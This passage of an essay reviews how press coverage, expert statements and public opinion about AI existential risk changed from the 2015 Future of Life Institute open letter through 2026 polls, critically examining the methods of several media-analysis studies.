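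Open Philanthropy's most serious worry was that some researchers had relabelled work they would have done anyway as relevant to AI safety, without trying to solve any open problem in controlling AI or making it reliable. FLI's broad definition of the subject made this easy. Its list of suitable topics included proving programs correct and making them more secure, which computer scientists had been doing for decades. Such work might still make AI safer, but a grant for it would not show that the researcher had taken up a new concern. Open Philanthropy did not name any such researchers or estimate how many there were, so the 37 grants are only an upper limit on the number of new research efforts the money started.

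## What later studies and events show about the 2015 picture

### Famous commentators and AI researchers

Sofge and Krakovna complained in 2015 that reporters were quoting famous people instead of specialists. Galanos (2018), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, made a similar complaint about the years from 2014 to 2018. Galanos, who studies technology and society, compiled a chronology of warnings that AI was an existential threat and traced their influence on policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. Galanos called the people who gave them "expanding experts" because they had expertise in other fields but questionable knowledge of AI. AI experts were largely absent from the debate, and Galanos recommended including them in policymaking.

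Galanos's doctoral thesis, *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), drew on interviews with 25 AI specialists in Britain. The specialists worried that hype would lead people to expect or fear more than researchers could deliver. Many also admitted that they often had to exaggerate slightly themselves to win funding.

The coverage of January 2015 supports Galanos on whom the press quoted. The letter did not mention an existential threat, so the signatures of Hinton, Bengio, LeCun, Hassabis and Horvitz do not contradict the claim that experts were absent from the debate about one. LeCun and Etzioni signed while dismissing the fear. Russell, who co-wrote the 2014 op-ed, is a better counterexample. *Diary of a Doomer*, a recollection of twelve years of arguing about AI risk, cites him in reply to the objection that the people who gave early warnings were not AI experts.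 His role shows that at least one leading specialist helped to shape the idea, though not that specialists led the discussion.

Some AI researchers had also raised the problem well before Musk and Hawking made it much better known. In 2009, The New York Times reported that a group of computer scientists was debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control over computer systems. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) quotes that article as an early example of a fear that later became more common.

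### What studies of press coverage measured

Horvitz, one of the organisers of the Puerto Rico conference, and Ethan Fast of Stanford examined more than three million New York Times articles from January 1986 to mid-2016. They extracted over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot" and paid three people to rate each one. The raters judged how optimistic each paragraph was about AI and marked which of fifteen hopes and fears it expressed, if any.

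The share of the newspaper's AI articles that expressed fear of losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and recent years. "Doomsday" was among the subject keywords most closely linked to AI in 2010–2015, along with "driverless vehicles" and "computer vision". Yet optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years.

The increase that Fast and Horvitz found is based on only 231 mentions of losing control of AI in thirty years. They counted a paragraph even if just one of the three raters saw the fear in it, and when they checked this rule on a different subject, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the labels were wrong. They did find a similar rise in Reddit posts between 2010 and 2015, which makes it less likely that the trend was limited to one newspaper. But they grouped the articles by year, so their results can't separate the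 effect of the open letter from that of Bostrom's book or Musk's remarks in 2014.

In *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, Nguyen and Hekman (2022) analysed 3,098 articles published from January 2010 to May 2021. Of these, 694 came from Wired, 1,249 from The Guardian, 701 from Gizmodo and 454 from The New York Times. To find frames, meaning the aspects of a subject that a story emphasises, the researchers had a computer give extra weight to words that were frequent in one article but uncommon in the rest, and then group articles with similar vocabularies. They used the ten most typical words in each group to name the frame.

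They settled on 14 frames. The largest was "Robots in Culture", with 691 articles, followed by AI research (564), automated services and products (298) and governance (294). Smaller ones covered subjects such as business, healthcare, games, weapons, the automation of jobs and competition with China. No frame concerned extinction or superintelligence, but that does not prove such stories were rare. The computer put each article in only one group, so a story about Bostrom's book could have ended up in "Robots in Culture", where "science", "fiction" and "book" were typical words.

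The annual number of articles nearly quadrupled between 2010 and 2015 and peaked in 2018. Governance was a minor subject before 2015, but the number of articles about it grew from two in 2012 to 84 in 2019. About 55% of the articles mentioned at least one of the four risks Nguyen and Hekman searched for: biased data, surveillance, cybercrime or cyberwar, and disinformation. They did not search for loss of control, the worry in the 2015 headlines, so this percentage does not measure it.

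Coverage became more critical over the decade, although Wired and Gizmodo were slightly more positive than the two newspapers. A few writers produced much of the coverage. Cade Metz wrote close to 200 articles for Wired and The New York Times, and George Dvorsky, who had signed the open letter, was one of Gizmodo's most prolific contributors on AI.

*Exploring the Relationship between the Coverage of AI in WIRED Magazine* (2024), a study by researchers at the Universitat Politècnica de València, looked at Wired alone. It analysed 4,265 articles that the magazine had tagged "artificial intelligence" between January 2018 and April 2023, using two programs that score the emotional tone of words. AFINN gives each listed word a value from −5 to +5 and adds the values up. VADER works similarly but adjusts for punctuation, capital letters and modifying words. Most articles scored above zero, which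 counted as positive, and the average positive and negative scores both grew stronger over the period. The researchers took this as a sign that opinion was becoming polarised.

Longer articles may explain why both scores rose. Each month's positive score was the number of positive words divided by the number of articles, and the negative score was calculated the same way. Neither score was adjusted for article length, and a longer article usually contains more words of both kinds. In the four outlets that Nguyen and Hekman studied, the average AI article grew from about 1,000 words in 2010 to about 1,400 in 2020. If Wired's articles were also growing after 2018, both scores could have risen without any change in opinion.

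Word-scoring also has trouble identifying what a writer approves of or fears. The open letter's signatories hoped for "the eradication of disease and poverty", but a program that treats "disease" and "poverty" as negative words would lower that sentence's score. The totals also include passages that have nothing to do with AI. In this sample, a quarter of the articles never used the words "AI" or "artificial intelligence", though most of these contained technical terms such as "machine learning". Another 29% used one of the two only once. Word-scoring can show that the general vocabulary of a large collection has changed, but it cannot distinguish a fear of extinction from a complaint about a bad chatbot.

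Neither study is enough to determine how Wired treated the letter and Musk's gift. The Valencia researchers' sample begins three years after the letter. Nguyen and Hekman's sample includes January 2015, but they give no separate results for that month.

For comparison, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) had people read and classify 208 articles for *Disappointment or hype?*. Nguyen had also worked on the four-outlet study. The articles came from The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. Benefits dominated in 46% of them and drawbacks in 37%. The most common complaint, found in over half, was that AI did not work well enough. Only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and the terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" were almost absent.

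So these newspapers still did not routinely discuss fear of extinction six years after the conference. Vicsek and colleagues acknowledged that one year of coverage in three newspapers was too little to describe the whole American press, and thought that articles after ChatGPT's release probably gave catastrophe more attention.

Their results also support the complaints from 2015 about reporters' choice of sources. Benefits dominated in 71% of articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, and in 12% of articles that quoted no such people. This suggests that quoting Musk and Hawking instead of Selman could have made a large difference to a story about the letter. It does not prove that the sources caused the difference, since reporters may choose different sources for different kinds of story.

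By about the beginning of 2017, Open Philanthropy's staff thought that popular articles had recently become somewhat more accurate about AI safety concerns and more sympathetic to the people who expressed them. They did not know how large the change was or how much the grants had contributed to it, and they gave no count of articles. Their impression is compatible with the finding that coverage grew more critical, since a reporter who is more critical of AI may well be more sympathetic to people worried about it.

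### From a call for research to a warning of extinction

In August 2015, few organisations worked on the dangers of advanced AI. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) listed a few relatively small institutes and put the annual budgets of two of them, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, at about $1 million each. Leading researchers had endorsed work on safety, but such work remained a very small part of AI research.

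In May 2023, many prominent researchers warned of extinction from AI, a danger the 2015 letter had avoided naming. They signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence declaring that reducing the "risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center, an American nonprofit, wanted to make the most severe risks easier to discuss and to show how many experts took them seriously. The Herald, a Scottish newspaper, reported more than 350 signatories, including Hinton, OpenAI's chief executive and senior figures at Google. Bengio also signed.

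The signatures on the 2023 statement are much stronger evidence of concern about extinction than those on the 2015 letter, because everyone who signed the statement agreed that extinction was a risk worth reducing. But the statement gave no probability, so a researcher who thought the chance was one in a thousand could reasonably have signed.

The later signatures also do not show what the same people believed in 2015, so it would be a mistake to count Hinton and Bengio as early believers just because their names are on both lists. The campaign group PauseAI quotes Hinton as saying that it might be sensible to stop developing these systems any further "if you take the existential risk seriously, as I now do". His "now" suggests he had changed his mind. Bengio played down the present danger when Sofge interviewed him in 2015. Their support for the 2023 statement is therefore evidence that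 the fear spread among leading researchers after the Puerto Rico conference.

LeCun did not sign the 2023 statement and continued to reject such fears, as he had in 2015. Other specialists also objected, including Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI and robotics at Sheffield, who said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI* that there was "no existential threat or any evidence for one". He was more concerned about inaccurate and prejudiced systems already in use in policing, job interviews and airports. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) described concern about the risk as prominent but still subject to criticism, particularly in the popular media. By this time the fear was mainstream in that many established researchers held it, but they had not reached a consensus.

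The Future of Life Institute's own demands changed even more. It asked for more research in 2015, a pause in 2023, and a ban on developing superintelligence in 2025. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that development could proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. The 2025 call has 134,015 signatures, about twelve times as many as the 2015 letter. Politicians, religious leaders, artists and celebrities signed alongside AI researchers, so the total is again a poor measure of expert opinion.

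Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, found a similar shift in the wider argument. They used computers to sort millions of newspaper articles and social media posts from 2018 to 2024 by topic, and interviewed 57 AI professionals in 2021 and 2023. One of the three main debates they identified centred on whether to slow down or speed up AI development.

Musk has remained worried, but he also founded an AI company, xAI, in 2023. *AI Industry Leaders*, a collection of quotations compiled by the campaign group ControlAI, includes his February 2025 estimate of a "20% chance of annihilation". The following month he told Senator Ted Cruz that the chance was 20%, or maybe 10%, within five to ten years. He did not explain in these remarks how he arrived at the numbers.

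### Public opinion by 2026

Public concern about AI is now widespread in the United States. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The nearest equivalent from 2015 may be a British Science Association survey, which Fast and Horvitz list under that year. It found that one in three people believed the rise of AI was a threat to humanity. The gap between the two figures partly reflects different countries and questions, since someone can be somewhat concerned about a possibility without believing that it is a threat.

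Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys about AI to see how much the wording matters. When pollsters offer a middle answer, many people take it, as 37% did in a Pew Research Center survey. Another 52% told Pew that they were more concerned than excited, and only 9% were more excited than concerned. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys, so this result does not depend on one pollster's wording.

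Most of this concern may not be about extinction. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said that Americans had significant worries about AI threatening humans but were "much more worried" about people using it to harm others. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64% held the view in its title, which someone might hold because of concerns about jobs, schools or fraud. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a September 2026 poll, found that Americans were optimistic about scientific advances from AI and wanted to slow its development but not stop it. That position is milder than FLI's proposed prohibition, although the prohibition would cover only superintelligence.
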